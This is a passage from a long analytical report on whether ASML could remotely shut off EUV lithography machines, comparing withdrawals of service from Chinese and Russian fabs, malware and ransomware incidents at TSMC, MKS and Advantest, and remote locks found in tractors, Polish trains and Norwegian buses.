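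An IT outage at ASML in late 2024 counts against keys that need very frequent renewal. It disrupted the company's offices, clean rooms and support departments worldwide on a Friday, and ASML fixed it that afternoon. DatacenterDynamics' *ASML suffers global IT outage* describes problems inside the company and in its contact with suppliers, but no stopped machines at customers. If EUV machines had needed to check in with ASML every few minutes, some would probably have stopped, unless the servers handling the check-ins were unaffected. A key valid for a week or a month would have outlasted the outage.

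A vendor needs no special software to refuse a machine's next service. Gilli and colleagues report that ASML has about 10,000 support engineers inside its customers' fabs, working twelve-hour shifts day and night. They train for close to a year in Taiwan, the United States and Germany before they may work on a machine unsupervised. Some of what they know is hard to write down. One engineer caught a coming failure by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose. If the hose had burst, the machine would have stopped.

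An occupier could not quickly replace these people, although any TSMC maintenance staff who stayed could do some of the work. However, refusing service does not fit the description "remote shut-off" well, because it would disable the machines gradually and Bloomberg's sources mentioned the need for spare parts separately from the shut-off.

ASML could also combine these methods by sending a stop command early and then refusing all help. The occupier would then have to restart the machine without the only company that makes it. This is a guess, but it is the simplest explanation of Bloomberg's report because it accounts for the remote action, the link to servicing and the need for parts without a hidden device.

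TSMC's own staff could disable the machines from inside the fab, without a connection to the Netherlands. Destroying the foundries would also disable the machines, and DatacenterDynamics notes that US military academics had suggested Taiwan do this if invaded, to make the island a less attractive target.

### The 2026 dispute over an EUV machine in China

On 19 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that an EUV machine might be in China, where ASML has been unable to sell such machines since 2019. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) adds that senior US officials, speaking anonymously, doubted the company's good faith and accused it of exporting EUV-related equipment. They declined to show Bloomberg any evidence because the information was sensitive.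 The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof that a machine was in China.

ASML rejected the accusation. Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that the company told Reuters it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one. ASML also argued that an EUV machine is very hard to move in secret. Each is about the size of a school bus, weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, and ASML builds them in small numbers.

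The denial covers only what ASML itself shipped to China, so it does not rule out a machine that a customer or smuggler moved there from another country. The words "specially designed" also leave out parts that fit both EUV and DUV machines. Loizos (2026), in *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China*, reports that the US officials' accusation included transport equipment. The two sides may therefore have been arguing partly about how to classify the same exports.

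On the question of smuggling, ASML says it knows where all its EUV machines are. About six weeks before the story broke, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Loizos that every machine the company has shipped is either in use at a customer that ASML monitors or has come back to the company in pieces. He also described an internal barrier between ASML's staff in China and its EUV technology, documents and training.

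ASML then supplied figures, which Gerstl's *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China* attributes to internal company documents that circulated in Washington. They list 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 retired, with none in China. A Chinese news article from July, 凤凰网's *担心EUV光刻机流到中国！荷兰将中国半导体列为极高风险* (2026), gives the same totals and specifies that the zero refers to mainland China, so it excludes TSMC's machines in Taiwan. The article adds that the document lists a serial number, customer and site for each of the 340 machines.

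Both accounts are second-hand, and neither reproduces the list or mentions an independent audit. The list is still better evidence than a bare denial, because ASML gave people in Washington specific claims to check. US officials could ask a chipmaker whether a particular machine was where ASML had listed it, and a false entry would be dangerous for a company that needs export licences.

The Dutch government avoided taking sides in public. Its foreign ministry told Reuters that it enforced its export rules very strictly and "steps in where necessary". An opposition MP then asked whether Washington had shared any evidence with the Netherlands. The trade minister's written reply of 10 July, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Sjoerdsma, 2026), states that the authorities act when there are grounds for enforcement and that there were currently none. The minister refused to discuss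 individual companies in public or say whether other countries had passed on information. But he agreed that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export controls.

The minister's officials had been more direct a week earlier. Their internal note, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), described the Bloomberg article as sharing "geruchten" (rumours). The minister's answer implies that Dutch investigators had no case in July, but it does not rule out that the Americans had given them some information.

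At the end of July, Gilli and colleagues still knew of no public evidence for the accusation. Signs of EUV work in China could also have another source. Shah and colleagues cite a December 2025 Reuters report that former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine there.

### Knowing a machine's state without controlling it

In the documents that Gerstl describes, ASML also claims that it can automatically detect interruptions, unusual behaviour and lost connections among its EUV machines. According to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026), Fouquet said in an interview in late 2026 that the company knows the location and operating state of every EUV machine.

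ASML could compile the list from sales records and visits by service engineers, which would give it the serial numbers, customers and sites even if every fab were offline. But ASML can automatically detect a lost connection only if the machine was connected before. If the claim holds for all 314 machines, then every one of them, including TSMC's, normally sends ASML some kind of signal.

ASML's claim is indirect evidence that TSMC's EUV machines are connected, which is useful because tool makers and network companies publish so little about what TSMC allows. It is not conclusive, because Gerstl does not explain how the detection works, and ASML was defending itself and may have described what it can do at most sites as though it applied to all of them.

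A fab could send status messages to ASML through a device that physically passes data in only one direction, so ASML would see at once that a machine had stopped but could not send a command to stop one. The messages would not have to include customers' proprietary data, which ASML told Bloomberg in 2024 it cannot access. A machine could report faults and running hours without revealing a recipe.

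ASML also might not be able to tell at first whether a signal was lost because of a network fault or because a fab had deliberately cut its link. If someone had smuggled a machine out, the lost signal could prompt ASML to send an engineer to check. In an invasion, ASML might learn from it only that it was too late to send a stop command.

In 2026, ASML reportedly argued that nobody could dismantle, move and restart an EUV machine without its help. It did not argue in any of these accounts that it could switch off a stolen machine, which would have been a strong reply to Washington. This omission is only weak evidence against a stop command, since a smuggler would presumably keep the machine offline. It is somewhat stronger evidence against an expiring key, which would disable a stolen machine even offline. But ASML may have made the argument in private, and it would have good reason not to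 advertise a shut-off to its customers.

### Later comments on a shut-off

As of early December 2026, neither ASML nor the Dutch government appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the 2024 claim. No engineer who knows the machines seems to have published an account of a shut-off.

The closest ASML has come to commenting on remote disabling is a statement about DUV tools. In November 2026, Fouquet argued against the tighter limits on servicing lithography machines in China that the proposed US MATCH Act would impose. According to 凤凰网's *ASML总裁急了* (2026), he said that cutting off service would not stop Chinese fabs from making chips, but would end ASML's control over tools it had already sold. The article sums up his argument as "service is control", meaning that a maker keeps its influence over a tool by maintaining it and supporting its software.

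"Control" here seems to mean influence over a customer that needs help, not the power to stop a machine by command. Fouquet expected other companies' teams to take over as soon as ASML left, and the article lists Nikon, Canon and Chinese firms as able to repair DUV tools. ASML would keep some control after leaving if it could shut off those tools without a service relationship, so his remarks are consistent with Bloomberg's account, in which the shut-off applies to EUV machines.

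Fouquet also had a commercial reason to emphasise what Washington would lose. China once provided as much as 41% of ASML's revenue, and servicing installed machines brings steady profit. His prediction that rivals would step in applies only to DUV, because ASML has no rival in EUV.

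## What happened when tool makers stopped servicing fabs

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a remote shut-off of a chipmaking tool, but tool makers have withdrawn service from working fabs several times. They stopped servicing a Chinese memory start-up in 2018, and its factory stopped operating within a month. They pulled staff from larger Chinese fabs in 2022, and sanctions cut Russian fabs off from official support after the invasion of Ukraine. These larger Chinese fabs and the Russian ones apparently kept running, with varying amounts of outside help.

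### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

The state-backed company Fujian Jinhua was building a plant on China's south-east coast to make DRAM, a common type of computer memory. At the end of October 2018, the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. According to The Register (2018), the department argued that Jinhua was probably using American technology and was a threat to the US firms that supply DRAM for military systems.

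The most detailed account of what followed is a Bloomberg report, which Caixin Global republished as *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). According to this version, Jinhua had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line making 5,000 usable wafers a month. Engineers from ASML and KLA were on the factory floor, advising Jinhua's staff on how to use the two companies' equipment. Applied Materials' people left on the day of the ban, and KLA and Lam recalled their engineers. Jinhua therefore lost help with its deposition, etch and measuring tools almost at once.

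The South China Morning Post version describes silent factories less than a month later, at a company that had been within months of full-scale production. *The US ban has caused JHICC operations to stagnate?* (2018), from the trade site SemiMedia, also reported on 27 November that the line had shut down completely, and added that European suppliers had left too. But it relied on other media and may have been repeating Bloomberg.

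Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* suggests that production ended more slowly. It reported early in 2019 that Jinhua would stop production within weeks because the company had nearly run out of imported materials. Both accounts can be true if a few tools kept running after most of the plant had stopped.

Jinhua was still learning to use its tools when the people teaching it left. The factory stopped within four weeks, which worn parts are unlikely to explain. It lost its supply of new tools, components and materials at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the loss of service alone. The case is good evidence that a government can stop a new fab in weeks by cutting it off from its suppliers, but much weaker evidence about an established chipmaker such as TSMC, which has its own maintenance staff and years of experience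 with its recipes.

### Yangtze Memory and other Chinese fabs, 2022

Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory, was further along when American tool makers pulled staff from its site in October 2022. The tool makers withdrew staff from YMTC and other Chinese fabs after new US rules restricted the help Americans could give to advanced chipmaking in China. The withdrawal mainly affected etch, deposition and measuring tools, the American companies' specialities. Flash memory depends heavily on etch and deposition because its memory cells sit in tall stacks of thin films.

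YMTC stayed in business, though it is unclear how much production it lost. According to SpaceWar, the House Select Committee found that YMTC and SMIC were among five restricted Chinese companies that ranked in the top 30 customers of all five leading tool makers between 2022 and 2024. YMTC would have had little reason to buy so much equipment if its lines had stopped for good. But that period began nine months before the staff left, so earlier orders may account for part of its ranking.

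The withdrawal was also incomplete, because the rules depended partly on who did the work and where a tool came from. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, Lam could not export an etch chamber from its American factories to an advanced Chinese fab, but it could legally sell the fab the same chamber made in Malaysia if no Americans took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML may still carry out basic maintenance on its lithography tools in China, but not upgrades that would significantly improve their performance.

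SMIC's continued production of 7-nanometre chips is therefore a poor test of how a fab runs without ASML's support, since ASML was still allowed to service the lithography tools. A newer case may also be inconclusive. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the US government had told Applied Materials, Lam and KLA of new restrictions on tools and materials for two Hua Hong plants. If output there falls, the cause could be a shortage of materials as much as a lack of service.

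### Old ASML machines in Russia

Russian fabs use much older equipment. In September 2024, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster NOS reported that Russia was making chips for weapons on old ASML machines, including a PAS 5500. They also reported that at least 170 spare parts for ASML machines had entered Russia since the start of the war.

Dutch ministers could not confirm that number or the contents of the shipments. In answers to MPs, published in the *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2024) of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, they accepted only the general point that strategic goods still reach Russia despite sanctions. They would not say how many ASML machines Russia has, because a company's past exports are confidential. They thought it possible that the machines made chips for the arms industry, but believed the industry still relied almost entirely on imported components.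 Weapons makers usually certify a design with specific chips, and exact copies are hard to produce.

Even if 170 is correct, it is weak evidence about production, because a shipment of 170 filters would keep a fab running for less time than a few lenses or lasers might, and the number of working machines is unknown. The reports make it plausible that a fab can get parts for an old tool through traders in other countries.

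The tools' age makes them easier to keep running. ASML still supports the PAS 5500, so smugglers can divert parts from the legal supply elsewhere. The machines also print much coarser patterns than a modern tool, so a small alignment error does less harm. A fab trying to make AI processors would not have either advantage to the same degree.

### Fouquet's case for staying in China

The proposed MATCH Act has made the effect of withdrawing service a political question. The Senate's version would end ASML's servicing of immersion DUV tools in China. These tools use a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer features, and SMIC uses them for its most advanced chips.

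In November 2026, Fouquet argued against cutting off service to Chinese fabs at an event held by the news company Semafor, where he appeared with Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state. He predicted that other companies would help the fabs keep running and that ASML would lose control of the tools, because it learns about their condition by maintaining them. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) gives his remarks in Chinese translation.

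He added that this had already happened to some of ASML's peers, which had stopped servicing their tools in fabs that were still working normally. That would be the strongest evidence for his position, but he did not name the companies or the fabs in the published remarks. He may have meant the American tools left behind in 2022. If so, his comment is useful testimony from someone who knows the industry well, but it doesn't include how much those fabs produced or how many tools they had to retire.

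Fouquet also warned that a complete cut-off would speed up China's own development. According to 凤凰网, he compared China to a person stranded in a desert who will plant a garden sooner if the food deliveries stop.

ASML has a lot of money at stake. China provided 33% of its revenue in 2025, and analysts expected about 20% in 2026, according to 凤凰网. But Fouquet had already taken the same position in earlier remarks reported by TrendForce, saying ASML wanted to keep repairing machines in China so that Chinese companies would not learn to maintain them alone and perhaps leak sensitive information.

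*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by an anonymous lithography engineer, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It estimates that China has 350 immersion tools worth more than $25 billion. If ASML left, the Chinese tool maker Shanghai Aishengna could service them and take them apart to copy the technology. The engineer considers the machines' operating data even more valuable, because ASML uses it to develop better tools and even the fabs cannot see it.

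### What a fab would run short of

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the opposing case. It states that immersion tools need specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML often does this work on site. With ASML's help, China's existing tools could run indefinitely, so the report recommends ending that help for any tool capable of making near-frontier chips. It does not estimate how long the tools would last afterwards.

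Getting parts is the most obvious problem. ASML accounts for 90% of immersion tool shipments, so few other companies have experience making comparable components. Nikon also builds immersion tools, and its engineers could probably clean, align and repair much of an ASML machine, but a Nikon lens or wafer stage would not simply fit into one. The light source is also specialised, and ASML gets it from Cymer, its subsidiary in California.

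Calibration might become a problem before anything broke. An American Enterprise Institute report counts more than 80 lithography steps in a 7-nanometre chip. A fab without EUV must expose the wafer two to four times for each of the dozen or so most critical layers, and each exposure must line up with the others. An alignment error that was harmless on an older chip could ruin a 7-nanometre one. The same report puts the yield of SMIC's 5-nanometre process as low as 20%, so SMIC has little room for further losses.

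A tool would normally keep running without software updates, but the fab would have to live with existing faults or fix them itself. The think tank says that Chinese fabs upgraded their ASML machines after delivery, and that local engineers reportedly kept developing ways to make 7-nanometre chips on older machines after the US restricted the relevant software in December 2024. People outside ASML can therefore change how its machines perform, but this doesn't mean they can replace a damaged lens.

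Fouquet predicts that the fabs would keep running, while the think tank wants to stop them from making near-frontier chips. Both could happen if the tools kept printing older designs but drifted too much for 7-nanometre production.

Chinese fabs would also only need to keep their ASML tools running until they could buy replacements, and forecasts of when that will be possible vary widely. UBS analysts expect high-volume manufacturing of Chinese immersion tools in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. 凤凰网 claims that one Chinese model entered mass production in 2026. @lithos_graphein rejects even a 2030 date, arguing that Nikon cannot get its immersion tools into advanced fabs even though they are as good as ASML's.

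In July 2026, Reuters reported that Aishengna was leading an effort to mass-produce immersion tools. ASML's shares fell about 10% in two days (Euronext, 2026). The fall is evidence that investors were concerned about ASML's future sales, but it doesn't show how well the Chinese tools work.

### Illustration: how quickly an unserviced fleet might stop

A simple model helps show why people can disagree so much about withdrawing service. Suppose that once every *M* months, on average, each tool needs a part that only its maker can supply. If these faults occur independently and at a constant rate, the share of tools that have never stopped after *t* months is e^(−*t*/*M*).

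If *M* and *t* are both six months, the share is e^(−1), or 37%. It falls to 14% after a year and 2% after two years. The value of *M* is invented. The six-month figure for immersion tools is a maintenance interval, and much of that maintenance may not need a part from ASML.

A fab would try to keep its tools running. It could stockpile spares, strip parts from stopped tools or hire someone else to make repairs, and each response changes the calculation differently.

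Stocks of spare parts delay the decline. If the fleet starts with one suitable spare per tool, all the tools keep running for about *M* months, until the stock runs out. The decline then follows the original curve.

Taking parts from stopped tools slows the loss of working tools, provided that different parts fail in different tools. Suppose there are four kinds of critical part, all equally likely to fail. A stopped tool lacks only one of them and can supply the other three. It then takes about four faults to remove one tool from production, so the share still able to run is e^(−*t*/4*M*). If the same part fails every time, the stopped tools can't supply a replacement because they all lack that part.

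**Third-party repair** makes the biggest difference if it works for most faults. If outside engineers can fix nine out of ten faults, only the remaining one in ten puts a tool out of action, and the number of working tools falls a tenth as fast.

The table applies each response separately to a large fleet with *M* at six months. It ignores the time that repairs take.

| Response | Able to run after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
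|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| One spare per tool, shared across the fleet | about 100% | 37% | 5% |
| Stripping stopped tools, four kinds of part | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| Third parties fix nine faults in ten | 90% | 82% | 67% |

China has many immersion tools that could be stripped for parts. Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports 343, including 270 ASML machines capable of making 7-nanometre chips. But competing fabs might refuse to share parts, and a part from one model might not fit another. Precision parts also have to be recalibrated after they are moved, a job the absent engineers used to do.

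The number of working tools is only a rough guide to output. A fab with spare lithography capacity could lose several machines without making fewer chips, but losing its only tool for some other step would halt every wafer that needed that step. The assumption that faults are independent could also be wrong. A software error or a bad batch of parts might stop many tools in the same week, and the fab might not find the cause without the tool maker's help.

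### Why EUV tools would be harder to keep running

None of these cases involved EUV tools, so the expectation that those would decline faster is based on how the machines work and on the fact that only ASML makes them.

An immersion tool focuses its light through lenses, but an EUV tool has to use mirrors in a vacuum because almost every material absorbs EUV light. Debris from 50,000 droplets of tin a second dulls one of those mirrors. The American Enterprise Institute says one machine has more than 100,000 parts. An EUV tool has more things that can go wrong than a DUV tool, and some of its most delicate components wear out in normal use.

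Third-party repair is the most effective response in the model, but it would be very difficult because ASML has no rival in EUV and the UBS analysts expect no viable Chinese alternative within a decade. Former ASML engineers might be able to help, but they would still need mirrors from Zeiss.

Stripping other tools for parts could work better for a large fab than for a smuggler. Someone with a single stolen EUV machine would have no others to take parts from. An occupier that captured TSMC's fabs would have the world's largest collection of EUV machines and could strip some to keep the rest running longer, but it would still lack ASML's support engineers.

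Bloomberg's sources did not specify how many days or months EUV machines would keep running without ASML's parts. That would depend on how many spares TSMC holds and which repairs its staff can do themselves.

### How withdrawal compares with a remote shut-off

Withdrawing service can halt a new fab like Jinhua almost as fast as shutting off its tools. An established fab would probably have months before it lost much production, and possibly years if other companies could repair its tools. Withdrawal would be likely to eventually stop production almost completely only if the toolmaker is irreplaceable, as ASML is for EUV.

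A fab would also have some warning before it lost servicing, because it would notice the engineers leaving. If a government first had to pass a law, the warning might come years ahead. Chinese fabs are already building up their own maintenance teams while the US debates the MATCH Act, according to 凤凰网. A remote shut-off would give them no time to prepare, at least the first time a tool maker used one.

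Withdrawing service could also weaken a tool maker's other powers over the fab. Remote sessions, software updates and much of the data depend on the service relationship, and a fab that had lost support would have little reason to leave the connection open. A maker that wanted to disable tools remotely would have to do so before it withdrew service, unless it had already installed something that would work offline. This is a technical reason to give Fouquet's point about control some weight, although he has a commercial interest in making it. ASML may have more influence over a customer while it can still threaten to withdraw service than after it has done so.

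## Recorded shutdowns in chip factories and in other industries

Malware has stopped chipmaking tools much faster than any of these withdrawals of service. In August 2018, a virus spread through TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and disrupted production for about three days. Later attacks on two suppliers, MKS Instruments and Advantest, hit the companies' own systems. None of these three incidents involved a tool maker shutting down a customer's tool. The closest precedents for such a shutdown involve tractors, trains and buses.

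### The virus at TSMC, August 2018

The outbreak began on the evening of Friday 3 August, when TSMC's staff installed a new tool that already had malware on it. As Chen reported in the Taipei Times, they connected it to the company's private network without first scanning it on an isolated system.

The malware was a variant of WannaCry, a worm that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. In 2017, WannaCry had encrypted files at companies around the world and displayed ransom demands. TSMC found no encrypted data and received no ransom demand. But infected computers crashed or kept restarting, and the tools they controlled could not process wafers.

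TSMC's private network linked its plants, so the worm could spread from the tool that brought it in to tools at other plants. TSMC acknowledged in its 2018 annual report that the firewalls had failed to contain it. Some fabs had many more infected tools than others. TSMC had about 80% of the affected tools working again by 2 p.m. on Sunday and the rest by Monday. The 7-nanometre fabs, its most advanced at the time, took longest to recover.

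On the Sunday, TSMC (2018) estimated that the outbreak would reduce its third-quarter revenue by about 3%. A day later it lowered the figure to 2%, or roughly $170 million. That is nearly two days of sales for the whole company, even though the virus missed many of its tools. TSMC expected to make up the late shipments in the fourth quarter, so most of that revenue was delayed rather than lost. It finally booked a loss of NT$2.6 billion ($85 million). A batch of contaminated photoresist cost it more the following January, NT$3.4 billion according to TSMC's accounts.

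TSMC had to bear the loss itself. Its finance chief, Lora Ho, said insurers covered only the theft of customers' personal data. She also told Bloomberg that viruses had attacked TSMC before but had never affected its production lines, according to Fortune's *iPhone Chipmaker Works to Recover After Getting Hit by Computer Virus* (2018).

It is still unclear how the malware got onto the tool. TSMC first blamed "misoperation" during software installation, which could mean that its own staff had introduced the virus. The company clarified in its annual report that the equipment contained the malware and that the staff's mistake was to install the equipment without noticing. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, denied rumours of a targeted attack, an insider or sabotage with a USB drive. He would not name the tool or its supplier, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tool was infected at the maker's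 factory or on the way to the fab.

TSMC did not mention a remote session in its accounts of the outbreak. The worm arrived with a new tool, so a fab with no remote connections could have had the same outbreak. The tool's supplier still mattered, because TSMC had trusted the software on a newly delivered machine. Wei said that TSMC had installed tens of thousands of tools and that new ones do not normally carry viruses.

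TSMC also depended on its suppliers to keep older tools secure. The worm spread through Windows 7 machines that lacked a security patch. Wei said it could not easily patch them all because each patch required the equipment supplier's cooperation and a pause in production. A fab that keeps tool makers out entirely may therefore leave its tools open to attacks that an update would prevent.

Afterwards, TSMC introduced an automated system to block the installation of unprotected tools and strengthened the firewalls between tools and between fabs. The industry also wrote security standards for new equipment.

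The outbreak is good evidence that one infected tool can stop others, whoever made them, and that several fabs owned by one company can fail together. It is much weaker evidence that several companies could fail together, because the worm spread over TSMC's own network, which would not have carried it to Samsung or Intel. Those companies would have been infected only if the same supplier had delivered infected tools to each of them and each had made the same mistake.

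TSMC was also lucky that nobody had designed this attack to damage a fab, for example by erasing recipes or calibration data.

### The ransomware attack on MKS Instruments, 2023

MKS Instruments is an American company that makes vacuum equipment, lasers and other components for chipmaking tools. On 3 February 2023, it discovered a ransomware attack. The attackers had encrypted business and manufacturing systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and may have stolen personal data. MKS temporarily shut some of its facilities to contain the damage.

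Ten days later, MKS told investors that the attack was affecting its vacuum and photonics divisions' ability to process orders, ship products and service customers' equipment. A third division, Materials Solutions, kept working normally. Board Cybersecurity (2023) reproduces both of the company's filings.

Before the attack, MKS had expected about $1 billion in revenue for the quarter. In late February, it estimated that it would lose at least $200 million of this (MKS Instruments, 2023), and actual revenue was $794 million. Sales to the chip industry fell by more than a third from the previous quarter and then partly recovered, as the table shows.

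| Quarter | MKS's total revenue | Revenue from the chip industry |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2022 | $1,085 million | $503 million |
| January–March 2023 | $794 million | $309 million |
| April–June 2023 | about $1,000 million | $440 million |

The attack caused only part of the fall in sales, since MKS Instruments had already expected lower sales that quarter. By early May, three months after it discovered the ransomware, the company had restored its operations worldwide.

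The attack very likely also affected at least one of the largest tool makers. On 16 February, Applied Materials (2023) forecast sales of about $6.40 billion for its next quarter, including a $250 million reduction because of a "cybersecurity event" at a supplier. Applied did not name the supplier and did not respond when The Record asked whether it was MKS. MKS is by far the most likely candidate given the timing, and Bloomberg made the same connection.

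The $250 million was a forecast, though news reports often give it as Applied's loss. In Applied Materials' *Q2 Fiscal 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), finance chief Brice Hill said that the company had "mitigated most" of the problem. Sales for the quarter were $6.63 billion, about $20 million less than the $6.65 billion Applied would have forecast in February without the attack. Other parts of the business may have done better than expected and hidden some of the damage, but Hill credited part of the improvement to the supplier's recovery.

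Remote access to fabs does not appear to have played a part. The attackers stopped MKS from shipping and servicing, so the effect was similar to an involuntary withdrawal of service. Applied's customers would mainly have had late deliveries. In their results, both companies reported lost and delayed sales but did not mention fabs having to stop.

MKS is also a supplier that competing tool makers share. Bloomberg's supply-chain analysis (BNN Bloomberg, 2023) lists TSMC, Samsung, Intel and ASML among MKS's customers. A fab that bought from two tool makers to protect itself could therefore still depend on MKS for parts in both makers' tools. This disruption was short enough for Applied to absorb within a quarter, but a longer one might have reached the fabs as their stocks of spare parts ran out.

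### The attack on Advantest, 2026

Advantest, the Japanese maker of chip-testing equipment, detected unusual activity on its computers on 15 February 2026. It isolated the affected systems and hired security specialists. According to The Record, the company preliminarily found that an intruder had entered parts of its network and deployed ransomware. In October, it began telling individuals that the hackers had stolen their personal information (Kovacs, 2026, *Advantest Discloses Data Breach Months After Ransomware Attack*).

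Advantest's preliminary findings concerned its own network, and the data it reported stolen came from its own servers. An intruder could have looked for a route to customers' testing machines through the company's remote-support connections, but neither the findings nor the theft is evidence that the attackers used those connections or reached a customer.

A ransomware attack on an equipment vendor can interrupt remote support, because a vendor that isolates its systems to stop the ransomware may also have to disconnect the computers its engineers use to help customers. The effect on a fab would depend on how quickly local engineers could take over.

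SEMI warns that ransomware groups know chipmakers cannot tolerate stoppages, because a few hours without production can cost millions of dollars. It also lists equipment suppliers among the many companies through which an attacker might reach a fab.

### Stolen tractors in Ukraine, 2022

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, including combine harvesters that cost $300,000 each. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN story by Fylyppov and Lister, reported that the soldiers moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya and then found that someone had locked them remotely. The owners used the machines' GPS equipment to track them to a village in Chechnya.

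This is the nearest parallel to an occupied chip factory, because an invading army captured expensive machines and apparently could not use them. But the evidence is thin, because CNN's source was an unnamed Ukrainian businessman, and DW and other outlets relied on CNN's account without independently confirming it.

It is also unclear who locked the machines. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits the dealership, Agrotek, rather than John Deere. If that is right, a local dealer could disable equipment it had sold or was storing. The difference matters because a government might have authority over a manufacturer but not over a dealer in another country, or the other way round.

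A remote lock could work in Chechnya only if the machines could still receive a signal. Modern farm equipment often has its own mobile connection, and thieves who don't know about it may leave it switched on.

### The locks in Newag's trains

The shutdown of trains in Poland did not require a signal from the manufacturer. Koleje Dolnośląskie, a railway operator in the south-west of the country, bought 11 Impuls trains from the Polish manufacturer Newag. Titterington (2024) explains in *Hacking a train* that they needed major maintenance after about five years and a million kilometres. An independent workshop, SPS, got the work instead of Newag. It serviced and reassembled the trains, but they would not move.

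Six of the operator's longest trains were soon out of service, so it had to reduce its timetable. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains*, Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of instructions did not mention one. Each idle train cost SPS more than $1,000 a day in penalties. When its mechanics and electricians could not find a fault, someone at the company searched the internet for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a group that had done well in hacking competitions.

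Three researchers from the group, MrTick, q3k and Redford, reverse-engineered the train's control software, working out what the program did from the code on the machine, without the manufacturer's source code. They presented the results in December 2023 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains*, the summary of that talk, describes a script called unlock.py that they used to get trains moving again.

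The researchers found several conditions that would lock a train. The simplest was a timer that locked the train permanently if it did not travel at 60 km/h or more for at least three minutes within a ten-day period. According to PC Gamer, a train could stand still that long for innocent reasons. Later versions waited 21 days and also checked the train's GPS position against a list of workshops owned by Newag's competitors, including one that belonged to SPS.

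404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* reports that once a lock took effect, it cut the train's power or disabled a compressor, which would look to a mechanic like a mechanical or electrical fault. This is more deceptive than an on-screen notice that a licence has expired, and it helps explain why SPS first looked for something broken.

Newag denies that it disabled the trains. It demanded that the operator withdraw the repaired trains, claiming that hackers had altered them and that the trains might be unsafe. 404 Media found that Newag could not support this claim. The researchers, who said they were completely certain of their findings, had found code that locked trains at particular competitors' addresses. It is hard to think of a safety reason for such code. The researchers' analysis alone cannot prove who wrote the code or who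 at Newag knew about it, but no other company would have gained so obviously from it.

By late 2024, there were six official investigations, two of them criminal, and other train operators had reported similar cases. In the summary of a second talk for the Chaos Computer Club, the researchers also said that operators had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock one train, a job that took ten minutes. By then, Newag had sued the researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition, so they were describing an opponent in court. However, they made their claims in public, where the operators could contradict them.

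The case is strong evidence that a lock can go unnoticed in a large industrial machine for years. It is also evidence that skilled outsiders can find one, but the outsiders in this case started looking only after the trains had stopped, and they knew roughly what to look for. If SPS had never won the maintenance contract, the location checks might still be there.

### The Norwegian bus test, 2025

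Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, checked buses for remote access before anything had gone wrong. In 2025, it tested a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. The tests took place inside a disused mine, according to Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*. The rock presumably blocked mobile signals, so the testers could control what each bus sent and received.

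The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, so the manufacturer had to make changes through a physical connection. The Yutong bus could receive them, and Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reported that Yutong had direct access to each bus for updates and diagnosis. The company could reach the system that controlled the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card in the bus. Ruter concluded that Yutong could therefore "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

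Some press reports made a stronger claim. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) opened by saying that the test had shown the buses' manufacturer "could remotely turn them off", although it quoted Ruter's more cautious wording in the next paragraph. Ruter had found a connection to an important system, but it had not seen Yutong stop a bus and did not report any code written for that purpose.

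Yutong denied that it could shut down buses remotely, even in theory. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnosis but not the systems that control the vehicle. This conflicts with Ruter's finding about the power supply, unless Yutong meant that it does not use that connection to change how a bus drives. A company rule about what it sends over a connection also does not technically limit what it could send.

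Ruter responded with stricter security requirements for the buses it buys and more protection against hacking. Ruter could not fully control the connection, which was reason enough to act without proving that Yutong had bad intentions.

### How far the comparison applies to fab tools

The three cases involve different ways of stopping a machine, and they would not work equally well in a fab.

| Machine | What stopped it, or could | Connection needed at that moment | Evidence |
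|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere farm machines | A remote lock | Yes | One unnamed businessman, through CNN |
| Newag trains | Timers and location checks in the control software | None to the manufacturer | Researchers' analysis of the code, which Newag disputes |
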